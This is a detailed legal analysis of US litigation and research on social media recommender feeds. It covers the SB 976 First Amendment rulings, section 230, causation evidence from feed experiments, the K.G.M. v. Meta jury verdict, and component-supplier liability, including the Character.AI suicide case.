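NetChoice first challenged the whole Act. Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, refused in 2024 to block the rules on feeds, and in 2025 the Ninth Circuit agreed. It reasoned that some feeds express a platform's own message and others mainly reflect users' "revealed preferences", so a judge would have to examine each company's system. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought separate suits. In its complaint, Meta (2025) argued that its "expressive choices" affect every feed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

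On 5 August 2026 Davila ruled against all three companies. According to his summary of their evidence in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026), each wanted to tell users roughly that they would find the recommended posts interesting. He held that the companies were not really saying this, because they left software to work out what was interesting. California's lawyers had compared the message to a sentence with a blank in it, and Davila agreed that editorial judgement lies in filling the blank. A company shows someone cat videos because its software predicts that the user will watch them, not because its directors think cats are good. Davila called the resulting feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

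The companies replied that people design the software and decide what it should maximise. Davila did not think that choosing to maximise engagement expressed anything. The companies also argued that personalisation could not be separated from content moderation, which *Moody* protects. Davila found that it could, because the companies first remove posts that break their rules and then rank what remains. He wrote that the rules carry a "moral valence" that the ranking lacks. For example, the rules condemn posts that encourage self-harm, but the recommender systems may still promote such posts.

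Shwartz and Davila reached opposite conclusions about similar software. Anderson's lawyers had called TikTok's feed an "expressive product" that told users the videos would interest them, and TikTok made nearly the same argument in California. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* that the state's lawyers, at a hearing in June, mentioned a girl who had lost consciousness after a blackout-challenge video reached her feed. The conclusions differed partly because TikTok conceded the point in *Anderson*, while in California Davila examined evidence on how each system worked.

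Calvert objects most strongly to the idea of moral valence, and he is right. A bookshop that fills its window with comic novels makes no moral judgement, but a state could not ban the display for that reason. He also argues that programmers make an editorial choice when they build software to find what users will enjoy, and that real feeds also apply the company's standards. Mike Masnick adds in Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) that lawmakers once made similar claims about television and video games, and that courts repeatedly struck down their attempts to restrict children's access.

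The line between moderation and ranking is also less clear than Davila suggests. When YouTube ranks videos, it promotes sources it considers reliable on medicine, and when X ranks posts, it lowers repeated posts by one author. Davila's conclusion is easier to defend than his reasoning, because neither company needs a teenager's viewing history to do this, and SB 976 leaves them free to continue. The Act restricts the use of that history, which is the part of ranking that best fits Davila's comparison to a mirror.

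Another objection applies whether or not the platform is speaking. *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) describes a brief in which EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation argue that teenagers have their own right to receive other people's speech, and that the Act stops them using the tools that deliver it. Davila had answered a similar argument from the companies by pointing out that minors can still search. Search works for a teenager who knows what to look for, but it is a poor way to discover something unexpected. In the Act's favour, it removes no posts, and a parent can consent to the personalised feed.

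The companies appealed, and Davila refused to suspend the rules in the meantime, finding that they had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). On 10 September they asked the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026). California answered on 6 October, arguing that personalised feeds are habit-forming and harm children (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026). The same companies have also sued over AB 1709, a newer California law that bars addictive feeds for minors (EPIC, *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*).

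### What the mirror does to section 230

Davila's ruling affects the argument about section 230, though he did not discuss the statute. Lawyers had often assumed that a platform would lose one protection only by gaining the other. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm alert, argues that a feed that merely reflects users' interests should keep its section 230 immunity, because the platform has added nothing of its own. That would leave injured users without damages while allowing states some room to regulate.

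But a judge could also decide that a feature is neither speech nor somebody else's information. The day after Davila's order, a New Mexico court held that section 230 does not protect Meta's product design, algorithms and engagement features, according to Crowell. A court that followed both rulings would give a recommender system no special protection. Crowell's lawyers see a similar risk for features that use generative AI to rewrite or add to users' posts, because the company would be helping to create the material.

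Companies still sometimes persuade a judge on both points. In December 2025 Judge DeMarchi dismissed a suit against TikTok and other platforms after indicating at a hearing that section 230 and the First Amendment probably barred many of the claims. King & Spalding, which represented TikTok, reported that she traced the alleged harms to protected decisions about content moderation, not to defects in the services.

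### When protected speech can still lead to liability

If a court follows Shwartz and treats the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, section 230 no longer bars Anderson's suit. But she is then suing over speech, and the First Amendment allows only a few kinds of suits over speech.

Defamation is the most familiar example of liability for speech. A newspaper has no constitutional right to ruin someone's reputation with a false statement of fact, but the claimant has to prove some fault. A private person usually has to show that the newspaper was at least careless about the truth, while a public official has to show that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

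Incitement is much narrower. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A company that wants teenagers to keep watching has no such intention, and a clip that praises fasting does not urge anyone to commit a crime.

Claimants have therefore tried negligence, and courts have usually rejected their claims. The closest precedent to *Anderson* is *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987). A 14-year-old boy died after apparently imitating a practice described in a *Hustler* article on self-asphyxiation. A jury awarded damages to his mother and a friend, but the Fifth Circuit reversed. The article had warned readers not to try the practice, and the judges would not hold a magazine liable for a reader's imitation unless the article had incited him.

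In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three girls murdered at a school in Paducah, Kentucky, sued companies that made video games, a film and websites the 14-year-old killer had used. The Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal. It held that the companies could not reasonably have foreseen the murders and that the killer's deliberate act broke the chain of causation. The judges relied mainly on Kentucky tort law, partly because liability would have raised serious constitutional problems.

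These rulings reflect a worry about how a negligence standard would affect everyone else. Millions of people may watch a film safely before one of them copies a scene from it. If a jury could then decide that a careful director would have left that scene out, directors would have to plan for their most vulnerable viewer. The judge in the mushroom-guide case gave a similar reason for refusing to apply strict liability.

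Courts have made an exception when the broadcaster itself created the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered money to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had foreseeably encouraged listeners to race.

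Anderson's lawyers could argue that TikTok was more like the radio station than *Hustler*. The magazine printed one article for anyone who bought it, while TikTok's software chose the video for a ten-year-old, allegedly after the company knew that other children had died. TikTok can reply that it offered no prize and did not make the video, and that publishers have always tried to reach interested readers. Anderson's argument is stronger if the wrong is sending a known danger to a child, because a rule against that would still let adults watch. It is weaker for the dieting clips, which are lawful and safe for most teenagers. To protect the few who cannot watch them safely, the company might have to keep a great deal of ordinary material from everyone under 18.

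### Meta's petition to the Supreme Court

A Nevada state court let the state's Attorney General pursue claims that Meta designed its services to addict young users. In August 2026 Meta asked the Supreme Court for protection from such suits, arguing that section 230 and the First Amendment each bar them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026).

Later that month Meta reached its $17 billion settlement with 47 states. A settlement that covered Nevada's claims would ordinarily end the petition, because the Court does not decide disputes the parties have resolved. The SB 976 appeal could still bring the issue to the Court. But that case is only about the First Amendment, so even a ruling that personalised feeds are not speech would leave open whether section 230 protects the companies that run them.

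## Can it be proved that a feed caused harm?

An injured user who gets past section 230 and the First Amendment still has to prove causation. In a lawsuit over a feed, that can require evidence of three different things:

- **exposure**, meaning that the ranking changed what people saw;
- **effect**, meaning that the change altered how people felt or behaved;
- **injury**, meaning that it harmed this particular claimant.

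Lawyers and campaigners often treat evidence of what a feed recommends, or of its average effect on users, as proof that it harmed a particular person. A researcher posing as a 13-year-old can show that an app recommends fasting clips to children, but not that the clips made a child ill. An experiment on thousands of users can detect a small average change in mood without identifying anyone whom the feed made ill.

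The liability models differ in how much of this they require.

| Type of claim | Exposure | Effect | Injury to a particular person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libel, against a publisher or distributor | Other people saw the statement | It would lower their opinion of the claimant | Damage to reputation, which courts sometimes presume |
| Negligence or product liability | Needed if the claim is about ranking | Needed | Needed |
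| Order or fine under safety rules | Needed if the rule is about ranking | Evidence of a risk is usually enough | Not needed |
| State lawsuit over misleading statements | Needed only if the statements were about it | Needed only if the statements were about it | Usually not needed |

Negligence and product claims therefore need the most evidence. They also require the harm to be foreseeable, which is why the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit over the Buffalo shooting failed.

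### Experiments on real feeds

Academics working with Meta ran the largest feed experiments during the American election of 2020. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They studied more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and gave some of them a feed in date order for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw fewer uncivil posts. Although the feed changed what users saw, the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation.

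In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues report an experiment from the summer of 2023. They paid American X users to stay on either a personalised feed or one in date order, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. The researchers did not need X's help because users could already choose between the two feeds.

About 1,200 of them had been using date order. Those who switched to the personalised feed used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of the group past about 5% of the others. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. People who switched from the personalised feed to date order showed no comparable change.

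The researchers think the personalised feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the ranking was turned off. If that is right, a company can't prove that its feed had no effect by showing that nothing changes when users turn it off. However, the people who had chosen to see posts in date order may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

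The study also provides clear evidence of exposure. Posts in the personalised feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in date order, and posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often. But Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being. Their sample was too small to rule out a small effect, and the average participant was about 50 years old, so the result provides little evidence about teenagers.

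A third experiment changed the ranking itself, using a browser extension that reordered X's feed as people used it (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group of users and added more of them for another. Each group had a control group whose feed stayed the same. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the changes in place for the last seven, and 1,256 adults completed it.

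Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American attitudes. In surveys inside the feed, reported anger also fell by about 5 points out of 100 with fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 with more. These emotional effects had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

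This is good evidence that changing a feed's order can change how people feel, because most participants noticed no difference in their feeds. But the effect was small given the size of the change. People in the first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than their control group, and their feelings moved by two points. The experiment also does not show that X's own ranking makes people more hostile. Gauthier and colleagues tested that ranking against date order and found no effect on hostility between the parties.

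In the browser experiment, Piccardi and colleagues moved posts according to their content. If a claimant relied on the effect they found, a judge who asks whether harmless posts would have caused the same injury would probably treat the claim as one about content. The experiment is more useful for showing that a safer design is feasible. The researchers found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes, although a larger study might have found one. But when Facebook tested a ranking that reduced objectionable posts, people opened the app less often.

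### Test accounts

Researchers can study exposure more cheaply by creating accounts and recording what the software recommends. In *Deadly by Design* (2022), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, described how its staff registered TikTok accounts as 13-year-olds, then paused on and liked videos about body image and mental health. TikTok recommended suicide content to one account within 2.6 minutes and eating-disorder content to another within eight. TikTok objected that the group had used few accounts for only 30 minutes each, and that real teenagers don't behave like this.

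Amnesty International's *Driven into Darkness* (2023) answers part of that objection because it includes a comparison. After five to six hours, almost half the videos shown to accounts that had signalled an interest in mental health were on that subject and potentially harmful. This was about ten times as many as were shown to accounts without that interest. The result supports the claim that lingering changes what a feed recommends, but it doesn't show how many real teenagers linger in the same way.

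Hosseinmardi and colleagues separated the effect of recommendations from users' own choices in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). Their automated accounts first watched the videos that real people had watched. Some accounts then kept watching what a real person had watched, while others followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material than the people did. At least for politics on YouTube, users' own choices led them to more partisan videos than the recommendations did. We can't assume the same is true of dieting clips on another app, but researchers could use the same method to study them.

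### The evidence on teenagers' mental health

None of the three feed experiments included children. Most research on teenagers measures something much broader than ranking, usually the hours they spend on social media or on screens in general.

Survey studies tend to find weak associations between technology use and well-being. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. Technology use was linked to lower well-being, but it accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being between adolescents. In *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the wider literature and concluded that it did not show that social media causes changes in adolescents' health across the population, though the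 committee took potential harms to individuals seriously.

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that teenage depression and anxiety rose in several countries in the early 2010s because smartphones and social media had replaced much of ordinary childhood. In a review for *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers replied that most of the evidence is correlational, and that young people who already have problems may use social media differently. The timing Haidt describes deserves an explanation, but many other things changed in those years, and a national trend cannot show whether a feed harmed a particular teenager.

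Some studies come closer to showing cause and effect. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, so *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) could compare students who had it with students who did not yet. The paper estimated that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. But Facebook introduced its News Feed only in September 2006, so most of this harm did not come from a ranked feed.

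Researchers have also paid people to stop using social media. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind with more than 35,000 users before the 2020 election. People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.06 standard deviations on a measure of happiness, anxiety and depression, compared with people who left for only one week. For Instagram the improvement was 0.04, concentrated among women under 25. These effects are real but small, and they come from removing the whole service. A product claim needs a comparison between the existing design and a safer one, which this kind of experiment doesn't provide.

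Companies' internal research is sometimes more specific. A leaked Facebook slide from 2019 stated that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure referred only to girls who already had such issues, and that many other girls said Instagram helped them. Both points weaken the slide as evidence about teenagers in general, but the first makes it more relevant to a claim by a user who already had such issues. The finding still relies on girls' own accounts of what caused their feelings.

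The word "addiction" is also in dispute. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists gambling disorder but no disorder for social media. In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*, Anderson and Wood (2025) found that 18% of adult Instagram users in their American sample thought they were at least somewhat addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. They argue that most heavy use is habit, and that calling it addiction makes people feel less able to change it.

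Whether heavy use of an app counts as an addiction matters less in court than it might seem. A teenager who loses sleep every night because of an app has been harmed whether or not a psychiatrist would call the behaviour an addiction. But the word helps plaintiffs' lawyers because it suggests that the user had no real choice. Without a diagnosis, they need other evidence that the design affected the user's control.

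### From an average to one patient

Even a reliable estimate of a feed's average effect doesn't show whether the feed made a particular plaintiff ill. In an invented example, doctors score the distress of 10,000 teenagers, and the scores follow a bell curve. About 228 teenagers score more than two standard deviations above the average, which the doctors count as severely ill. A new feed then raises everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations, slightly more than the effects in the studies of Facebook and Instagram. Using the same cutoff, the number of severely ill teenagers rises to about 287.

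For public health this is a serious result, since a small average change has produced 59 more cases, an increase of 26%. But if one of the 287 sues, the chance that the feed made the difference is only about one in five:

(287 − 228) / 287 = 0.21

A civil claimant normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If statistics were the only evidence, a claimant could show this only if the feed had more than doubled the number of cases. The Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), when families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Under that rule all 287 teenagers would lose, even though the feed had made 59 of them ill. A regulator could order a change without knowing which 59 they were.

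In the example, the feed affects everyone equally, but real feeds probably don't. If a feed harms only teenagers with a history of anorexia, it could double their risk while the average effect across all users stays close to zero. A small average effect therefore doesn't refute an individual claim, but the claimant needs evidence about the individual, such as when the symptoms began and what else was happening at the time. The first jury to hear a case of this kind relied on such evidence.

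### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian, testified that she had started using social media as early as age six, according to MyNewsLA's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026). She blamed the design of Instagram and YouTube for an addiction that had worsened her depression and anxiety. Her case was a bellwether, a test of how juries might respond to thousands of similar claims. TikTok and Snap settled with her before trial.

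According to the R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, K.G.M.'s lawyers criticised infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendation systems that keep selecting material to hold a user's attention, rather than any one post or video. Their case therefore included ranking, which the federal judge in the parallel lawsuits had excluded from the design claims in 2023.

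Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who had dismissed the product liability claims in 2023, sent the case to a jury in November 2025. In her order (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025), she agreed that Meta could argue that content had caused K.G.M.'s injuries. But K.G.M. had evidence that Instagram's features drew her into compulsive viewing and were "a substantial factor in causing her harm". Under California's standard jury instruction, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it does not have to be the only cause.

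Two months earlier, Kuhl had allowed most of the plaintiffs' expert testimony, provided that it focused on design, as Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) reported. One of the experts at trial was Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who treats addiction and compared social media to a drug. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told jurors that he distinguished clinical addiction from "problematic use". K.G.M.'s lawyers also showed them internal documents, including one in which Meta's staff discussed attracting children before they became teenagers. Such documents are good evidence of what a company wanted or knew, but much weaker evidence of how its app affected K.G.M.

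Meta's lawyers emphasised her turbulent home life and argued that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube's lawyers argued that she had spent about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos. The substantial-factor test made Meta's argument easier to reject, because jurors could accept that her home life had harmed her and still find that Instagram had contributed.

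### Keeping content out of the trial

Because of section 230, Kuhl repeatedly told the jurors not to consider content, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Content was difficult to keep out of the trial. Meta's lawyer Paul Schmidt wanted to tell jurors about the company's tools without letting K.G.M.'s side criticise them. Her lawyer Josh Autry replied that if the companies presented any evidence about content, he would respond with evidence of what they had failed to police. "It doesn't matter if you crack a window or kick it down," he told the judge, MLex reported. Kuhl worried that evidence about content practices could confuse the jury.

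The separation protected the companies from evidence about disturbing posts that other people had written. It also made their best explanation, that particular posts had harmed K.G.M., risky to present, because jurors might then have heard why Instagram had kept showing her those posts. The trial therefore gave jurors an incomplete picture of her experience, since anyone using infinite scroll is also looking at content.

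### What the jury decided

Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that the jury found against both companies on 25 March 2026, after deliberating for more than 40 hours over nine days. Only nine of the twelve jurors had to agree, because this was a civil case in California.

The jury decided K.G.M.'s case on negligence, not strict product liability. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, jurors found that the company was negligent in the platform's "design or operation" and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They reached the same conclusions about Meta and found that both companies had negligently failed to warn users.

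Product law still influenced the result. On the *Verdict Form* for Meta, jurors had to decide whether "a reasonable platform designer or operator" would have warned of the danger. California's standard question about a dangerous product is almost identical but refers to a manufacturer or seller. So the failure-to-warn claim, which Kuhl had dismissed in 2023 when it was brought under product law, reached the jury as a negligence claim.

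The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and held Meta responsible for 70% of it. It also found that the companies had acted with malice, and added $3 million in punitive damages.

| | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| YouTube | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |
| Both | $3 million | $3 million | $6 million |

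The 70% is a judgement about responsibility, because no experiment could measure how much each of two apps contributed to one person's depression. The phrase "design or operation" is so broad that nobody can tell which feature the jurors blamed. Some may have blamed the recommender system, and others autoplay or notifications. The verdict shows that a claimant can persuade a jury with evidence about her own life, without proof that feeds harm the average teenager. It is not evidence that feeds have that effect, and it can't settle the disagreement between Haidt and Odgers.

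Causation is harder to judge than whether the companies took reasonable care. The law firm Armstrong Teasdale (2026) observed that jurors did not need "a Ph.D. in engineering" to understand the case, which is true of reasonable care. But even a specialist would struggle to say how K.G.M. would have fared if Instagram had been designed differently.

### The motions and the appeals

Both companies asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta argued that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. YouTube's lawyers said that she had "directly targeted speech" by attacking likes, notifications and curated feeds. They also argued that the punitive damages could not stand because she had not shown that YouTube believed it was harming young people.

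Kuhl refused both requests on 9 June. She held that section 230 does not address the companies' design choices, and she relied on her instructions to the jury about content. Those instructions are a reasonable answer to the complaint that jurors punished the companies for users' posts. They don't fully answer Meta's point about causation, since jurors who ignore the posts cannot easily judge whether the posts caused the harm.

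Both companies appealed in July. Appeals courts rarely reconsider a jury's view of the facts if substantial evidence supports it, so the companies probably have a better chance with their legal arguments about section 230 and free speech than with arguments about the science.

A second Los Angeles trial might have shown whether other juries would agree, but it ended during jury selection. Meta settled on 30 October (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). A company may settle because it fears losing on causation or because a trial would cost more than the settlement, so these agreements are not evidence that the companies' apps harmed anyone.

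### New Mexico and Tennessee

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico. The jurors found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they accepted the state's argument that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its services.

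The award was more than 60 times K.G.M.'s, but the state had less to prove about any one child. Jurors counted thousands of violations, and each added to the penalty. State investigators had posed as children online, much as researchers do with test accounts. The state also alleged that Instagram's algorithms had recommended would-be abusers' accounts to children, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube mean for tech companies' accountability*. Evidence of exposure is especially useful in such a case because it can help to show that a company misled parents about its app's safety, even if investigators haven't found a child whom the app injured.

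A judge decided the second part of the case on 6 August, finding that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety. Meta had to pay another $567 million, according to The Star's *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (2026). *A look at major lawsuits against Meta, other social media companies* (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026) reported that the judge also ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, restrictions on AI chatbots and mandatory warnings. A nuisance claim concerns harm to the whole community, so population studies fit it better than they fit a claim like K.G.M.'s. Meta disputes the jury's verdict.

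Tennessee's trial of Meta ended without a verdict, so the jurors never decided what the company's internal documents proved. The jury in Nashville heard opening statements on 27 July 2026 about whether Meta had ignored Instagram's risks to minors, according to CVN's *State of Tennessee v. META Platforms Inc., et al* (2026). Hall (2026) reported in *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media* that the documents were central to the state's case. Meta's settlement with the states stopped the trial on 26 August, when it was close to its end.

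### Proving the case about the dieting clips

Exposure would be the easiest thing for the family in the running case to prove. The video app's records should show which clips the 15-year-old saw and for how long. An engineer could rerun the ranking with no weight on lingering and compare the two feeds. The comparison would become less reliable over time, because a teenager who had seen different clips would have responded differently. Still, it could show whether that weight started the drift towards starvation clips.

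The company's own experiments would probably be more useful than published research for showing the effect on users. Companies routinely test changes on some users and compare them with the rest. If the app had once reduced the weight on lingering and then received fewer reports of distress from teenagers, the family's experts could use that result. An outside researcher would need the company's cooperation, or a tool like the browser extension, to produce similar evidence.

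Injury would be the hardest to prove. A teenager who is developing an eating disorder may linger on dieting clips because of the illness, so the behaviour that the family says made the feed drift could itself be an early symptom. Medical records might help establish the order of events. If the teenager was eating normally in March, the feed changed in April and the first symptoms appeared in June, the family has a plausible case. If a doctor had noted worrying weight loss in February, the company will argue that the feed reflected an existing illness. The family could reply that the feed made the illness worse, and that contribution might be enough under California's test.

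They would also face a difficulty if the jury had to ignore content. It would hear that the feed held the teenager's attention for hours, but not that the feed had moved from recipes to praise of starvation. K.G.M. largely avoided this difficulty because her claim was about compulsive use.

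## How each model divides responsibility among authors, deployers and platforms

The Los Angeles jury divided responsibility for K.G.M.'s compensation between two companies that had each built and run their own feeds, and assigned Meta 70%. In this report's running example, one firm wrote the ranking software and another tuned it and ran the feed, so even if the family can prove that the feed made the teenager ill, they still have to decide whom to sue.

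The table lists what a claim against each party would require and the main defence. The app company appears twice because it is both the deployer that set the weights and the platform that hosted the clips.

| Model | Software author (the vendor) | Deployer (the app company) | Platform (the app company) | Uploader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Proof: it helped to publish an unlawful clip. Defence: it chose and hosted nothing, and section 230 may cover it. | Proof: it chose to recommend an unlawful clip. Defence: section 230, then the First Amendment. | Proof: it published an unlawful clip. Defence: section 230. | Proof: the clip was unlawful and harmed the teenager. Defence: the clip was lawful, or made no difference by itself. |
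| Distributor | Proof: it knew of an unlawful clip and helped to pass it on. Defence: it never saw the clips. | Proof: it kept recommending an unlawful clip after a warning. Defence: nobody identified the clip; in most US courts, section 230. | Proof: it left an unlawful clip up after a warning. Defence: it removed the clip promptly; in most US courts, section 230. | Same as under publishing. |
| Product | Proof: its software was defective, or it substantially helped to build the software into a defective app, and this caused the illness. Defence: the software is not a product, or the app company's changes caused the defect. | Proof: the tuned feed was defective and caused the illness. Defence: the feed is a service, the clips caused the harm, or section 230 applies. | Proof: another part of the app, such as its age checks, was defective and caused the illness. Defence: hosting is a service,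 or section 230 applies. | No claim, because a clip is not a product. |
| Building safety | Proof: its engineers broke a professional duty, if a law like Wylie's proposal existed. Defence: no such duty applies in Britain or the EU. | Proof, by a regulator: it failed to assess or reduce the risks of its ranking. Defence: it followed the code or took proportionate steps. | Proof, by a regulator: it failed to protect children from harmful material. Defence: the same. | The safety duties do not apply to uploaders. |

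The uploaders' liability hardly changes between the two models, because it depends on whether a clip was unlawful. The family's only realistic claim against the vendor is under product law, which has detailed rules for supply chains because manufacturers have long bought parts from one another.

### When the maker of a part has to pay

In American law, the supplier of a component can be liable for harm from the finished product if the component was defective and caused the harm. Even if the component was sound, the supplier can be liable if it substantially participated in building the component into the product, and the combination was defective and caused the harm. A firm that sells a good motor is not liable just because a customer fits it to a lawnmower with no blade guard, but it might be liable if its own engineers helped to design the mower.

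If the vendor's model drifts towards extreme clips whatever weights its customers choose, the family can argue that the part was defective. If the software only ranks clips according to the weights it receives, it is more like the motor, and the family would need evidence that the vendor's engineers helped the app company choose those weights.

Both arguments require the software to be a product, and that requirement was the obstacle in *Rodgers v. Christie*. A New Jersey court released a man before trial, and days later he allegedly murdered June Rodgers's son. The state's release system uses the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that estimates whether a defendant will flee or endanger the public. Rodgers sued the foundation responsible for the formula under New Jersey's product liability law.

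In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), Judge Cheryl Krause of the Third Circuit rejected the claim for two reasons. First, the foundation had not distributed the formula commercially, a finding Rodgers did not challenge. Second, the formula was neither tangible property nor anything like it. Krause agreed with the trial judge that information, guidance, ideas and recommendations are not products, and that strict liability for distributing ideas would raise serious First Amendment concerns.

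The first reason would not help a vendor that sells licences, but the second could help it a great deal, because a recommender system is also a formula that produces recommendations. *Rodgers* could also limit how much plaintiffs gain from *Anderson*, the blackout-challenge case, which the same court decided four years later. A parent might defeat a section 230 defence by arguing that a recommendation is TikTok's own speech, then lose the strict liability claim because recommendations are not products.

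*Rodgers* is weak authority, though. The opinion is short and does not bind later courts, and Krause noted that Rodgers had barely engaged with the definition of a product. *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), from the foundation's successor, Arnold Ventures, reported that the trial judge had also found that the formula "merely informs a judge's decision". A judge can read a risk score and disagree with it, but an autoplaying feed simply plays the clip with the highest score, so its formula works more like a machine than like advice.

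### Google and the chatbot

In a case about a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida was more receptive to a claim against a supplier. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with AI characters on the Character A.I. app. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, which former Google engineers had founded. She also sued Google, which did not run the app. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* describes how Google later licensed the technology, hired back key engineers and supplied cloud computing.

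In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, who had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, let the claim against Google as a component manufacturer proceed. Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the model behind the app, and had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. Conway added that it would not have been enough to allege that Character Technologies had used technology similar to a model whose workings Google had made public.

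Garcia also had to show that Google had substantially participated in building its technology into the app. Conway relied on allegations that Google had supplied computing infrastructure, including specialised chips, without which the app "wouldn't be a product". This is the less convincing part of the ruling, because nearly every app depends on somebody's servers, and supplying them does not mean helping to design the app. Google denied making or running the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

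Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Garcia alleged that Google's staff had researched the dangers of its models, which could show that Google actually knew the app was defective. Conway distinguished *Taamneh*, the Islamic State case, because Twitter had offered the same service to everyone, while Google had allegedly tailored its services to one customer. In the running case, test results that showed the model drifting could be evidence that the vendor knew it was helping to put a defective app on the market.

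A feed vendor would still have better defences than Google had. A feed shows other people's clips, so the vendor could invoke section 230, and the uploaders might share the blame. A chatbot has no uploaders because it generates its own words. Conway also treated the app as a product only for claims about its defects, not for claims about ideas expressed in it, and a feed vendor's lawyers would argue that the danger came from the ideas in the clips.

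### Section 230 and the makers of tools

Section 230(c)(1) protects providers of an "interactive computer service", which the statute defines to include an "access software provider". Section 230(f)(4) defines that term as a provider of software or tools that do any of several listed tasks, including "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". That is a good description of what a recommender system does, so the immunity can cover a firm that wrote the software but hosts nothing.

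The second condition is that the firm must provide or enable "computer access by multiple users to a computer server". In *Zango v. Kaspersky Lab* (2009), the Ninth Circuit held that a maker of security software met this condition because its customers' software connected to its servers for updates. That case involved the separate protection for blocking objectionable material, which uses the same definition.

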